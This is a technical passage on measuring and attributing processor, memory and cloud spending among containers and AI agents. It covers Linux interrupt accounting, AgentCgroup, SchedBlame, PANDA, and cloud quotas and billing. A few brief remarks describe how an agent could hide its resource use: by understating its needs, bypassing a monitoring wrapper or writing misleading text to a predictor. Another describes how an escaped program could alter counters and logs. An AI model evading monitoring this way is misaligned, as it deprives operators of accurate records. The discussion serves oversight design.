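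An experiment tested the effect with 48 threads on one processor core of a server running Linux 5.10. Each thread exchanged small messages with a partner on another server, so all of them did the same work. The kernel charged more to threads that happened to be running when more packets arrived, and its scheduler then made those threads wait longer for their next turn. More packets built up during the wait, which made the next charge larger. With default accounting, the slowest one in a thousand messages took at least 1,139 microseconds. The option increased this by 4.7%, and the patch reduced it to 415 microseconds.

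The patch removes the wrong charge from the interrupted thread but does not charge the receiver. It also leaves a smaller error, as threads on the receiving server that ran nearly identical code still differed by up to 3% in processor time. On the sending side, Zuo and colleagues found that packet handling had displaced the threads' data from the processor's cache, which slowed the threads' own code. Reassigning interrupt time cannot correct for that slowdown.

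The table applies each approach to containers A and B, each of which caused 5 seconds of use.

| What the kernel does with packet-handling time | Total for A | Total for B | In neither total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges the interrupted process | 7 s | 2 s | 1 s | Linux default |
| Leaves interrupt time out | 5 s | 2 s | 3 s | Build option in standard Linux |
| Adds it back to the interrupted group's reported total | 7 s | 2 s | 1 s | Patch under discussion in May 2025 |
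| Charges the receiving container | 5 s | 5 s | 0 s | Research system from 2018 |

The standard kernel gained another partial remedy when *Merge tag 'sched-psi-2022-10-14'* (2022) added a measure of interrupt pressure, the time processes lose to interrupt handling. An operator can read it for each control group. It would show that A was losing time but not that B's traffic was responsible. The measure depends on the same build option, and Cui's patch *docs* was still adding it to the kernel's guide to pressure measurements in July 2026.

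### Who should pay for indirect work

Charging all indirect work to whoever caused it would be fairer and would protect the provider's income. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that a processor core can earn at most $900 a year. A guest that uses an extra 70% of a core without being charged could cost its provider up to $630 a year in capacity it cannot sell.

The main objections are complexity and speed. A system like Iron needs changes deep in the kernel, and it adds work for every packet or batch of packets. Even light accounting can slow the kernel. Stultz (2024), in another *sched* patch, reported that a common system call had slowed from about 243 to 282 nanoseconds between Linux 5.10 and 6.1. The fix, now in the standard kernel, moved the accounting for interrupt pressure to code that runs less often. Shao avoided the busiest code for the same reason.

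Some developers think the error is tolerable. In a 2020 exchange that Schneider joined in *arm64*, kernel developers discussed whether to turn the option off by default on Arm processors. Thomas Gleixner called ignoring interrupt time "naive at best". Another developer replied that interrupt time was system overhead and belonged in the "error margin".

An error margin is reasonable for small, accidental errors, but Ahern's figures are not small and errors can be deliberate. *Houdini's Escape* (Gao and colleagues, 2019) measured a container consuming up to 200 times its processor limit. *Demons in the Shared Kernel* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) identified 1,010 resources that containers share inside the Linux kernel, many without adequate limits. According to Gao's project summary, *Securing Containers in Multi Tenant Environment via Augmenting Linux Control Groups*, developers have fixed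 several of the flaws the project reported in container software. Operators need to update that software as well as the kernel.

Even perfect measurement does not always settle whom to charge. A container does not choose which packets arrive, so if the kernel charges the receiver, an outsider can use up an agent's allowance by sending it unwanted traffic. If the system then drops the agent's packets, it will drop wanted ones too. Charging the sender is also difficult when the sender is on another network or has forged its address.

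Neighbours also affect how much processor time a packet takes, as the fourfold difference under Xen shows. If an operator charged for the exact time used, an agent's bill would rise when another agent was busy. The operator could instead set a fixed price per packet, which the Iron-related patent application allows for. The bill would then be predictable but would no longer match the processor time used.

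Other work has no single cause. The host writes its own logs, checks its own health and runs security scans whether or not any particular agent is active. The documented rules for memory and delayed writes assign shared use to one owner, but this work may have no suitable owner. An operator could divide it equally among the agents, or in proportion to their other use as VASE does, though the busiest agent would then be charged most for a health check that doesn't depend on how busy it is. The operator could also record this work in a separate account for the host and recover the cost through the general price. This last option seems best for attribution because it keeps an arbitrary division out of the agents' records.

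### Why a container escape is a different failure

In all these cases the kernel still controls its records, so an investigator who knows its charging rules can test for errors and estimate their size. This is no longer possible after a full container escape, in which a program breaks out of its container and takes control of the host. The program can then change the counters, move processes between groups or edit the logs. The host's figures are no longer independent evidence, even if they look normal, and older records stored on the same machine are also in doubt. The investigator has to rely on records that the program could not reach, such as the cloud provider's own measurements, logs already sent to another machine or accounts that an outside party can check.

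### Applying the results to current systems and to agents

A test on one kernel shows that an error can occur in that kernel and how large it was under the tested workload, but the figures may not apply to another version. While working on Linux 4.11, developers introduced an error in how the kernel counted the background thread's time, and Torvalds accepted a fix for it in *Merge branch 'sched-urgent-for-linus'*. An upgrade can therefore change an agent's recorded use even if the agent behaves the same way.

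The slowdown from an accounting error can also shrink while the error remains. When Zuo and colleagues repeated their experiments on Linux 6.12, which has a newer scheduler, correct accounting sped up the slowest responses by a factor of at most 1.15, compared with 2.7 on Linux 5.10. They explain that the newer scheduler tends not to preserve differences between threads that often sleep and wake, so a wrong charge has less effect on which thread runs next. An operator therefore cannot infer from a small slowdown after an upgrade that the charges are now correct.

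None of these experiments ran AI agents. An agent that sends text to a model and waits for an answer creates little traffic, so the sixfold slowdown is a poor guide to its usual effect on others. An agent that downloads large datasets or drives many browser pages is closer to the tested workloads. Counting bytes is not enough to estimate an agent's effect. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, messages of 64 and 1,024 bytes reached about the same peak rate, so processor use at these sizes depended mainly on the number of messages.

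Operators can add up the processor time charged to all the containers on their own machines and compare the sum with each machine's total, which reveals time that the kernel charged to no container. This comparison misses time charged to the wrong container. To detect that, they can run a fixed calculation in one container, with and without normal agent traffic in the others, and see whether its recorded processor time rises. A rise can also come from competition for the processor's cache, so it is only an upper estimate of the wrong charge. To find out which agent's traffic caused the wrong charge, the operator also needs a record of which agent received the packets.

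## Measurements of coding agents and of contention between containers

The experiments on network traffic used ordinary server programs. Zheng and colleagues measured AI agents at work in the February 2026 study that introduced AgentCgroup. A later tool, SchedBlame, records which containers were running while another waited for a processor.

### How much coding agents use, and when

Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on tasks from a public software-engineering benchmark. They used one machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory, and gave each task its own container without resource limits. The agent did 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash, a model running on the machine's own GPU, and repeated 33 of them with Claude Haiku 4.5, which it reached over the internet. The study's total of 144 tasks includes these repeats. The researchers measured processor and memory use once a second and logged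 the time of each tool call.

Early in a task, a container used about 185 MB of memory, which the harness needed just to run. Tool calls such as test runs and package installations then raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB for one to two seconds at a time. The most extreme task, on a medical imaging library, averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. The study's peak-to-average ratio of 15.4 comes from this one task. Processor use was low, averaging 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM.

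An operator can often match a burst of memory use to a tool call by timing alone. Tool calls took up only half of the time with Haiku, but 98.5% of memory bursts above 300 MB fell within them. With GLM, the share was 67.3%. The tool's name helps less, because most of the heavy work went through the shell, the program that runs typed commands, and peak memory differed 13.7-fold between shell calls, depending on the command.

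In the paper's main results, start-up and tool calls took 56% to 74% of task time, and the model took the rest. The paper's conclusion gives 55% to 60%. With Haiku, sub-agents accounted for 43.2% of tool time, so a container's total can include a lot of sub-agent work. GLM did nearly all its work through the shell.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, measured agents for coding, web search and answering questions from a document collection. In their coding tests, peak memory was only two to four times the average. They averaged over whole benchmarks and measured only the containers that ran the tools, so their figure does not contradict Zheng and colleagues' single extreme case.

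One shared container served every request to their search and question-answering agents. For question answering, it held up to 98 GB on average, mostly a search index. As with other shared services, that total does not show how much of the use each agent caused.

The two studies also disagree about which resource runs out first. Zheng and colleagues say it is memory, since 128 GB can hold only 32 to 64 agents that each peak at 2 to 4 GB. Choi and colleagues point out that this is an estimate from single runs. When they ran requests at the same time, question answering ran short of processor time, and one coding benchmark wrote about 200 MB a second to a disk with a maximum of 207 MB a second. An operator who tracks only memory would miss both problems.

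### What periodic readings miss

A monitor that reads memory once a second takes only one or two readings during a burst of one to two seconds, and may miss its peak. Zheng and colleagues saw memory change by up to 2.9 GB within one second, so the true peaks may have been higher than those they recorded.

Slower monitoring misses most bursts. If a burst lasts 1.5 seconds and can start at any moment, a monitor that takes a reading every 15 seconds has a 10% chance of catching it. With one reading a minute, the chance is 2.5%.

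Processor time is easier to measure because the kernel keeps a running total, so each reading includes everything an agent has used since the last one, although it does not show when. Averages can still hide large peaks. In their tests of TideSand, Li and colleagues sampled every 250 milliseconds and found that a sandbox's peak processor use was 25 times its mean in one workload and 4 to 16 times in the others.

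The kernel can report the highest memory use a control group has reached, including peaks between readings. But if the group covers a whole container, this figure does not show which tool call caused the peak or how long it lasted.

Memory can also stay in use after the tool call that needed it has ended. In an example from *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), memory levelled off at about 150 MB after a burst of 469 MB, while the agent waited for the model. Zheng and colleagues found that agents often repeated the same tests several times, and in the worst case the repeats left 502 MB unreleased. It is fair to charge an agent for memory it still holds, but a reading taken during a later tool call will include memory left over from an earlier one.

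### Why past use is a weak guide to abnormal use

Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times with the same set-up. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. Three runs of one task are weak evidence, but studies of token use also find large differences between runs. Tokens are the units of text by which providers usually charge for model use. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the most expensive run of a coding problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest, and expensive runs tended to view and edit the same file repeatedly. *TokenCast* (2026) cites differences of up to 30-fold between runs of one task.

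An alarm that compares an agent's total with its past totals has to allow for this variation. To avoid flagging the longest of the three runs above, it would have to accept totals of up to 402 seconds. It would then miss 180 seconds of unrelated work added to the shortest run. A lower threshold would catch more unrelated work but also flag runs that did only their assigned work.

Comparing different tasks is harder still. Peak memory in Zheng and colleagues' study ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB, and the number of exchanges with the model hardly predicted it (the correlation was below 0.11).

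It helps to know what the agent is about to do. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of predicting which actions would need more than 1,024 MiB (about 1.07 GB) of memory:

| Information used | Heavy actions caught | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Memory use of the previous action | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Content of the coming action | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Content and earlier use together | 82.9% | 77.3% |

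The previous action's resource use was a poor predictor by itself, but combining earlier use with the action's content removed many false warnings. A monitor could also compare use with content after an action runs, since 500 MB is ordinary for a test run but odd for a command that only checks which files have changed. However, Zhang and colleagues designed their predictor to schedule honest work. It relies partly on text that the agent writes, and an agent trying to hide its use could make that text misleading.

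### A control group for each tool call

With one control group per container, the same memory limit covers every tool call. Demand is near its peak less than 2% of the time, so Zheng and colleagues estimate that setting the limit at the peak wastes over 90% of the reserved memory. If the operator sets the limit near average demand, the kernel will kill processes during bursts. The agent may then lose everything in its context, and a new run may take a different path.

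AgentCgroup gives each agent a control group and each tool call a temporary child group inside it. A small wrapper program sits between the harness and the shell, so the harness needs no changes. When the harness runs a command, the wrapper creates a child group and moves the command's process into it. Normally, any processes the command starts join the same group. When the command ends, the wrapper records how long it took and its highest memory use, then deletes the group.

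This largely solves the sampling problem for memory, because the kernel tracks peak memory use continuously and the figure covers only one tool call. It also separates the tool's memory use from the harness's baseline.

The wrapper covers only tool calls made through the shell. If the harness itself reads a file or contacts a remote service, any local resource use stays in the agent's main group. Files in memory are still charged to whichever group loaded them first, so a later tool call may use them without being charged. AgentCgroup names each child group by process number and time, so an operator still needs the harness's log to find out which sub-agent made a call.

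Enforcement relies partly on the agent, which can declare before a tool call whether it expects to need much memory or little. The wrapper sets a soft limit to match. When memory runs short, eBPF programs in the kernel slow lower-priority work and then freeze it, to avoid killing it. If the kernel does kill a call, the wrapper reports to the agent how much memory the call used and suggests trying something smaller.

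Zheng and colleagues tested AgentCgroup's enforcement by replaying recorded memory use from three agent sessions at 50 times normal speed. The sessions, one high-priority and two low-priority, together needed about 1,233 MB. With 1,100 MB available and no AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the low-priority sessions. With AgentCgroup, all three finished, and the high-priority session took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, AgentCgroup cut the 95th-percentile delay for the high-priority session's memory requests by 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds. The prototype needed a modified kernel.

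Later comparisons have been less favourable. Zhang and colleagues compared AgentCgroup with their own system on a virtual machine with 8 GB of memory. AgentCgroup took 293.4 minutes to finish a batch of scientific tasks, while their system took 7.9 minutes. When Li and colleagues adapted AgentCgroup's control method for their TideSand tests, only 52% to 84% of tool calls finished within 10% of their normal time, depending on the workload. Both groups had designed competing systems, and both measured speed. Nobody has yet published a check of whether the records for each tool call are accurate.

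AgentCgroup is a tool for sharing a machine among cooperative agents. Its evaluation did not include an agent that understates its needs or avoids the wrapper, so the results do not show whether the tool resists evasion. A false declaration would probably distort the limits more than the usage totals, because the kernel counts an agent's processes in its main group whatever the agent declares.

### Who ran while another container waited

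Competition for a machine can change an agent's results as well as its speed. In one test, Li and colleagues used a benchmark that scored programs by how fast they ran. When they scored the same finished programs on an overcrowded machine, the scores changed by 77% on average, compared with 1% when they repeated the test with reserved resources. An agent that seems to have become slow or wasteful may only have been sharing its machine with other demanding workloads.

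Linux can report how long a container waited for a processor, but its standard records do not show which containers were running in the meantime. In *SchedBlame*, Li, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe a tool that records this, which they use on production machines at the Chinese transport company DiDi. Whenever a processor switches from one process to another, the tool's eBPF programs record which container was running, for how long, and which of the monitored containers were waiting for that processor.

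The blame that container c bears for delaying container t is the processor time that c used while t was waiting for the same processor:

B(c, t) = Σₖ ∫ run(c, k, τ) × wait(t, k, τ) dτ

Here run(c, k, τ) is 1 if c is running on processor k at time τ, and 0 otherwise. Likewise, wait(t, k, τ) is 1 if t has a process that is ready to run on processor k but is not running. The integral adds up the time when both are 1, and the sum covers all processors.

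To show how serious the delay was, SchedBlame compares it with the processor time that the container wanted. This demand, D, has four parts:

D = R + I + E + T

R is the time the container ran, and I is the time it waited behind its own processes. E is the time it waited behind other containers, which equals the sum of their blame, and T is the time its own quota held it back. The external contention ratio is r = E / D, the share of its demand that the container lost to other containers.

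Suppose a container has one second of demand:

| Part of demand | Time |
|---|---|
| Running (R) | 400 ms |
| Waiting behind its own processes (I) | 100 ms |
| Waiting behind other containers (E) | 300 ms |
| Held back by its own quota (T) | 200 ms |
| Total demand (D) | 1,000 ms |

The ratio is 300 / 1,000, or 0.3. If container X ran for 210 of the 300 milliseconds and container Y for the other 90, X took time equal to 21% of the container's demand and Y took 9%. The remedy depends on where the container lost the most time. Moving X to another machine could recover up to 210 milliseconds, but the 200 milliseconds lost to the quota would remain until the operator raised the quota.

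A second of demand can differ from a second of elapsed time because one process in a container may wait while another process in the same container runs. On a single processor, the 100 milliseconds of I would therefore overlap with R.

SchedBlame calculates the ratio every second and raises an alert when it exceeds the 99th percentile of the container's last 600 readings. If contention rises and stays high, the new level soon becomes part of the baseline and the alerts stop.

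### Cost and sources of error

Li, Zhang and Wang measured SchedBlame's overhead on a 96-core production host while the tool monitored 84 containers and kept every record. The throughput of a Redis database fell by about 1%, and the program that processes the records used about 6% of one core. This overhead is low enough to leave the tool running, so it can catch contention that would end before an engineer could start investigating.

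An operator can reduce the overhead further by keeping a random fraction p of the records and dividing each recorded time by p. The estimate is right on average, and its relative standard error is √((1 − p) / (p × n)), where n is the number of records before sampling, all assumed to be of equal length. If a tenth of the records are kept, the error is about 9.5% for 1,000 records and about 95% for 10. Sampling therefore works well only for long contention, which produces many records.

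Li, Zhang and Wang have not yet tested how accurately SchedBlame assigns blame. They list 20 sources of error and consider quotas on a parent control group the most serious. SchedBlame attributes a delay to a quota only if the quota is set on the container's own group. If the 200 milliseconds in the example came from a parent group's quota, SchedBlame could attribute them to whichever containers ran in that time, and the ratio could rise from 0.3 to 0.5. An operator who sets a quota on an agent's main group and gives its sub-agents their own groups inside it would run into this error.

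SchedBlame also treats a child group as separate from its parent. If it monitored only an agent's main group under AgentCgroup, it would miss delays to the tool calls, which run in child groups. Monitoring each tool call would be difficult because the default version can monitor only 84 groups at once, and a short call could end before SchedBlame began monitoring it.

Other errors arise because SchedBlame records which containers are waiting only at the end of each stretch of running. If X runs for 10 milliseconds and another container starts waiting after 8, X gets 10 milliseconds of blame but caused only 2 milliseconds of delay. If a container stops waiting before the stretch ends, X gets no blame for that delay. These errors tend to cancel out over many switches, but lost records don't, because they always lower the totals and are more common on busy machines.

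SchedBlame covers only waiting for a processor under Linux's ordinary scheduler. It leaves out real-time processes and competition for memory bandwidth or the processor's cache. Packet handling involves no switch between processes, so SchedBlame would probably count it as the interrupted container's running time and blame that container for another's traffic.

### Why blame is not a usage total

Blame measures the delay that a container caused, which can be very different from the amount it used. Suppose the kernel recorded the following during the second in the example:

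| Container | Processor time used | Time it ran while the delayed container waited |
|---|---|---|
| X | 250 ms | 210 ms |
| Y | 800 ms | 90 ms |
| Z | 900 ms | 0 ms |

X caused most of the delay, although it used the least processor time. Z used the most and would owe the most under a charge for processor time, but it ran on a processor that the delayed container was not waiting for. An operator who removed Z as the heaviest user would not have reduced the delay.

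The blame recorded against a container can also exceed the processor time it used. If two other monitored containers were also waiting for the same processor during X's 210 milliseconds, SchedBlame would record 210 milliseconds against X for each of the three waiting containers. The total would be 630 milliseconds, although X used only 250. Each figure is correct for the container that waited, but treating the sum as X's processor use would count the same time three times.

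Blame also does not imply misconduct, since X may have stayed within its quota and the operator may have put too many containers on the machine. Blame is useful for deciding which container to move or slow down, but an operator needs the totals from each control group to enforce a quota or look for hidden use.

### Tracing compared with statistical inference

Earlier tools for tracing the scheduler captured only part of the contention between containers. One from Netflix, described by Li, Zhang and Wang, records which container displaced another from a processor. Because it counts these events, it can miss a container that waits 100 milliseconds while others take turns, if none of them displaces it directly.

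The main alternative is to use ordinary monitoring data to infer which container caused a slowdown. If one container's performance drops whenever another is busy, the busy one may be the cause. This method doesn't require tracing individual switches, and it can cover slowdowns from shared caches, memory, disks and networks as well as processor queues.

Inferring which container is causing contention becomes unreliable when several containers are affected at once. *PANDA* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined records from a Google data centre where machines ran 50 to 100 tasks each. Of the records with at least one affected task, 43% had several. An established method, applied to two affected tasks on the same machine, identified different culprits 69% of the time.

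Their own method, PANDA, pools records from many machines. For each job, it compares processor use, u, with a measure of slowdown on the same machine, s, and calculates a coefficient:

a = Σ(u × s) / Σ(u²)

A job's coefficient is high if machines tend to be slow when the job is busy on them. When a machine slows down, PANDA multiplies each job's coefficient by the job's current processor use and flags the job with the highest result as the suspected cause.

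Zhou and colleagues tested PANDA on jobs that Google's engineers knew to be disruptive. On average, it ranked these jobs at the 82.6th percentile of suspects, compared with about the 54th and 56th for two older methods. Random guessing would give the 50th. This is a large improvement, but with around 30 suspects on a machine, several innocent jobs still rank above the typical culprit.

PANDA may work less well for AI agents than for the jobs in Google's data. It relies on jobs behaving alike each time they run, and over 90% of the jobs in that data had tasks that reappeared weekly. Agents vary much more from run to run, as the three runs of one task show. The slowdown data also came from 10-second samples taken every five minutes, so a two-second burst has only about a 4% chance of overlapping one.

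Schiavo, Milanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference for Quantifying Noisy Neighbor Effects in Multi-Tenant Cloud Environments*, ran four steady workloads beside a fifth that they could make disruptive, so they knew which workload was causing the interference. They took readings every two seconds and applied the Granger causality test, which checks whether past readings from one workload improve predictions of another's. In all ten rounds, the test linked the disruptive workload to the ones it was slowing.

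The test also found about 20 links when the disruptive workload was switched off, and 35 when it was at its worst. An operator who did not already know which workload was disruptive would have to distinguish its links from these background ones. Granger causality shows only that one series helps predict another, although Schiavo and colleagues treat the result as proof of cause. Two agents that start work in response to the same signal can look linked even if neither affects the other.

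SchedBlame provides the stronger evidence about waits for a processor, because it records which containers were running instead of inferring this from patterns. But nobody has measured its accuracy, whereas Zhou and colleagues have at least tested PANDA against known culprits. Li, Zhang and Wang suggest using a statistical method to find the machines worth examining, then SchedBlame to identify the containers responsible.

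## What cloud quotas and bills show about an agent

Kernel counters and scheduler traces cover machines the operator controls. When an agent calls a model or another cloud service, the provider measures the use, and the operator sees only what the provider reports. Providers usually report use by account, project or credential, not by agent.

### Where quotas apply

Providers limit model use mainly by tokens per minute. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models through its Bedrock cloud service. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*, each quota covers one account's use of one model in one Region, which is a group of data centres in the same area. All the agents in an account therefore share the same quota for a given model and Region, whichever credentials they use.

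Microsoft's cloud, Azure, sets a separate quota for each region, model and type of deployment within a subscription, which is a unit of billing. Customers can divide a quota among deployments, which are named set-ups of a model, each with its own limit. A customer with a quota of 240,000 tokens a minute can create one deployment with the full amount or two with 120,000 each. An operator could cap an agent by giving it its own deployment, but this would be unwieldy for hundreds of short-lived agents.

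Google applies limits on its Gemini models per project. A reply to Hardev_Sra in the Google developer forum thread *Are the Gemini API limits per project/account or per key?* explains that all the keys in a project share one quota, so giving each agent its own key does not give it its own limit. The limits depend on the project's usage tier, which rises with total spending on the linked billing account, according to Google's *Rate limits*. Google also limits how fast customers can spend, from $200 per ten minutes on the highest paid tier to $10 on the lowest, which still allows $1,440 a day.

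OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* explains that the company's rate limits apply to a project's use of a model. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes limits on a whole organisation, which can also set its own limits for the workspaces it creates for teams or applications.

### Why quota use differs from billed use

A provider has to decide whether to accept a request before it knows how long the reply will be. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* explains that Bedrock first reduces the quota by the input tokens plus the longest reply that the request allows. When the request ends, Bedrock replaces this deduction with one based on the actual reply. Each output token may then count as 5, 10 or 15 tokens, depending on the model. In AWS's example, a request to Claude Sonnet 4 with 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens uses 1,500 tokens of quota, but AWS bills for 1,100.

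In another of AWS's examples, a request temporarily takes 36,000 tokens from the quota, but the final deduction is only 9,000. If ten agents shared a quota of 100,000 tokens a minute, AWS would accept two such requests at once but refuse a third, even though the final deductions for all three would total only 27,000.

Microsoft also uses an estimate, based partly on the request's character count. It counts unsuccessful requests towards the limit, including some that it never bills. An agent that keeps repeating a failed request can therefore use up a quota that others need while adding little to the bill. Microsoft may temporarily lower a deployment's limit when demand is high. So a refused request is weak evidence that the agent making it, or any other agent, used too much.

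These quotas limit the rate of use but do little to limit the total. A deployment that ran at 240,000 tokens a minute for 30 days would process about 10.4 billion tokens without exceeding its quota.

### Limits that stop use and alerts that only report it

Providers use the word "budget" both for controls that stop spending and for controls that only send a message.

| Control | What it covers | What happens at the set amount |
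|---|---|---|
| AWS budget alert | Costs that the customer selects | AWS sends a message and use continues |
| AWS budget action | Permissions or machines that the customer selects | AWS removes permissions or stops machines |
| Google alerts-only budget | Costs that the customer selects | Google sends a message and use continues |
| Google spend cap | One service in one project | Google pauses new use of that service |
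| OpenAI spend alert | An organisation or project | OpenAI sends a message and use continues |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | An organisation or project | OpenAI refuses requests |
| Anthropic spend limit | An organisation or workspace | Anthropic refuses requests |

Spending can exceed a limit even when reaching it stops further use. OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that recorded spending can slightly exceed a hard limit because the limit takes time to apply. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* advises setting a cap a little below the true maximum, because the customer still pays for any overrun. After a cap takes effect, Google lets requests already in progress finish and keeps charging for storage and other resources that remain in place.

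Google enforces its spending caps faster by estimating costs from list prices, so a cap may trigger before a discounted customer's bill reaches it. The caps cover only four services, including the Gemini API. If someone lifts a cap by hand, it does not trigger again that month unless they raise the amount.

AWS budgets work more slowly, updating up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. AWS warns that a customer may overspend before the alert arrives. Agents that together spend $50 an hour could spend $600 in a 12-hour gap. AWS sends an alert based on actual costs only once per budget period. Alerts based on forecasts need about five weeks of past use, which a new group of agents will not have.

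A budget action that stops a machine can fail in an ordinary configuration. If the machine belongs to an automatically managed group, the service that manages the group may start a replacement. AWS recommends adding a second action that removes the permissions the group uses to start machines.

OpenAI's project limits have changed from enforced to advisory and back. When OpenAI introduced them in May 2024, it said it would reject requests above the limit (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI*). A customer later reported in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Project limits not being respected*, that support staff had confirmed the limits were now only notifications and the documentation was wrong. Another thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes later wording that says requests continue past the limit. OpenAI now offers hard limits again, but customers have to turn them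 on. An operator who depends on a limit should test it periodically with a small amount in a separate project.

### How late the figures arrive

Bedrock costs can take up to 24 hours to appear in AWS's reports, according to AWS's *IAM principal attribution*. Google usually publishes actual costs within a day but sometimes takes longer. Azure exports are usually updated daily, according to *Data Health & Freshness* by Cloudaware, a company that collects cloud billing data. Anthropic's figures typically appear within five minutes.

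Early billing figures can also change. Cloudaware notes that AWS may post some charges and discounts days or weeks after the month ends, and that Microsoft and Google also adjust earlier figures. AWS's *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data* distinguishes the invoice, which is what the customer owes, from the data behind AWS's cost charts and budgets. An operator who wants to charge agents or teams for their exact share has to wait until the month's figures are final.

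### How a bill is divided

The most reliable way to divide usage is to give each party a separate account or project, because the provider then totals each one separately. On AWS, each account also has its own quotas. Operators can do this for teams or long-running agents, but sub-agents that run for only a few minutes would need far too many accounts.

Labels, which AWS calls tags, are a simpler method. The operator attaches a label, such as a team or agent name, to a resource or credential, and the provider adds up the costs for each label. On AWS, an administrator must first activate the label for billing, and it applies only to later costs, so an operator cannot divide an unexplained bill by adding labels afterwards.

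A bill can also be divided by the identity that made each request. Teams that shared an AWS account used to see their Bedrock model costs as "a single line item", in AWS's words. In April 2026, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role* (2026) that bills could show these costs by user and by role, an identity that programs take on temporarily. If ten agents take on the same role, they share one total unless the operator labels each agent's session. Every request in a session carries the same label, so the bill still cannot separate agents that share a session.

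Bedrock's billing methods break costs down no further than dollars per day for each type of use, as AWS's *Track usage and costs in Amazon Bedrock* explains, so an operator who wants more detail needs the request logs, which can record the tokens in every call. The caller can also add a label to each request. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026) reports that this feature was extended to two more kinds of call in May. These request labels never appear on the bill. AWS's *Frequently asked questions* adds that Bedrock accepts calls without them, and that a cost worked out from the logs is an estimate that leaves out discounts and commitments unless the operator includes them.

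Many organisations send all their model requests through a gateway, a program that passes them on to the provider. The gateway can record the agent, time and token count of every request. It can also make the provider's bill less informative, because Bedrock records the gateway's own role as the caller. AWS recommends that the gateway take on its role separately for each user, or label each request, and a gateway can do the same for each agent.

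agentgateway's *Invoice-grade attribution*, the documentation of one such program, distinguishes its own cost estimates from the provider's charges. It can pass an identity it has checked into AWS's billing records, so that the invoice itself shows the division. This is stronger evidence than a label that the agent writes itself. The operator still has to compare gateway records with the bill, to find requests that reached the provider by another route.

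### Amazon's list of attribution failures

AWS's *Agent cost visibility and attribution* warns that when costs are reported only by account, a team cannot separate the cost of an agent that coordinates work from the cost of the agents that do it. AWS also says that applying an agreed set of labels inconsistently to model calls, programs and data "silently breaks" attribution to agents and workflows. If an agent has labels on its model calls but not on the programs it runs, its total looks complete but is too low.

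AWS also describes workflows in which nothing links the agents that pass work to each other. Each agent's cost may look reasonable by itself while the cost of coordinating them grows unnoticed. AWS recommends an identifier that follows the task through every handoff, and a separate identifier for the customer when agents serve several customers.

The guidance ranks organisations on five levels. At the first, costs are visible only for the account as a whole, and teams find out about problems from the bill. At the second, agents and workflows have labels, but coverage is uneven. An identifier doesn't pass through every agent call, tool call and use of stored memory until the third level. AWS gives no figures for how many customers are at each level, and several of the remedies are products it sells, so the list is evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often.

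AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends budgets for each reasoning cycle, task and day, with automatic cut-offs. Account budgets that update every 8 to 12 hours cannot enforce the cycle and task limits, so the harness or gateway has to count use as it happens.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports can separate

OpenAI's *Usage* describes reports that break down model use by project, user, key and model, and costs by project, key and type of charge. The reports have no field for an agent. An operator who gives each agent its own key can see each agent's token use and costs, but OpenAI reports some services in less detail. For example, it counts sessions of its code-running tool only by project.

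Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* can break down token use by API key, workspace and model for each minute, but it breaks down costs only by workspace or type of charge, for each day. Anthropic therefore reports an agent's cost directly only if the agent has its own workspace. If the agent has only its own key, the operator has to calculate the cost from the agent's tokens.

Anthropic's cost report includes code execution, which its usage report omits. The cost report leaves out Priority Tier, a service with its own billing arrangement, which appears in the usage report. Requests from Anthropic's web-based testing tool have no API key. Anthropic's *Get Cost Over Time* describes a report for Claude Enterprise customers that gives costs by the minute and can break them down by product, model and other categories, but not by agent.

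Both companies count usage by sub-agents that share their parent's key in the parent's total. The minute-by-minute token figures can help separate that usage if the harness recorded when each sub-agent ran, but not when several ran at once.

### Ten agents and a $1,400 bill

Suppose ten agents share one credential and a monthly budget of $1,000, and the bill for the month is $1,400. The bill shows that requests made with the credential cost $1,400 in total. It does not show that all ten agents used the credential, that nobody else did, or that any of the agents did something wrong. Nothing on the bill supports dividing the total equally and attributing $140 to each agent.

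The operator should first check whether the budget was an alert or a hard limit. If it was an alert, it was not meant to stop usage at $1,000. If it was a hard limit, a 40% overrun is much more than the small delay OpenAI describes would cause, and the limit may never have been turned on.

The bill can narrow the search by date. If it shows $308 on each of days 3 and 4 and $28 on every other day of a 30-day month, something unusual happened on those two days. The operator needs other records to find out which agent was involved.

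| Record | What it adds in this case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bill by day and type of use | $616 of the cost fell on two days | Which agents made the requests |
| Gateway log of each request | J used $600 at list prices, and the others $100 each | Whether any requests bypassed the gateway |
| Harness log | J started a large job on day 3 and finished on day 4 | Whether the job was worth its cost |
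| Record of who set the task | The person who asked J to do it | Whether that person knew the likely cost |

The gateway's figures add up to $1,500, more than the $1,400 bill, because they leave out a discount. If the discount applied equally to all requests, the operator can multiply each figure by 1,400 / 1,500. J's share becomes $560 and each of the others' about $93.33. If the discount varied by model, the operator would need to adjust each model's figures separately.

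Assigning the $400 excess also requires a rule. If each agent had an allowance of $100, J exceeded its allowance by $460 and the other nine together spent $60 less than theirs, which gives the net excess of $400. Under that rule, J is responsible for all of it. If the rule instead charges whoever spends after the budget runs out, J owes nothing, because total spending passed $1,000 on day 16, long after J had finished, and the other nine agents spent the last $400. Since the same records give different results under different rules, an operator who wants to charge the excess to someone should choose the rule before the month begins.

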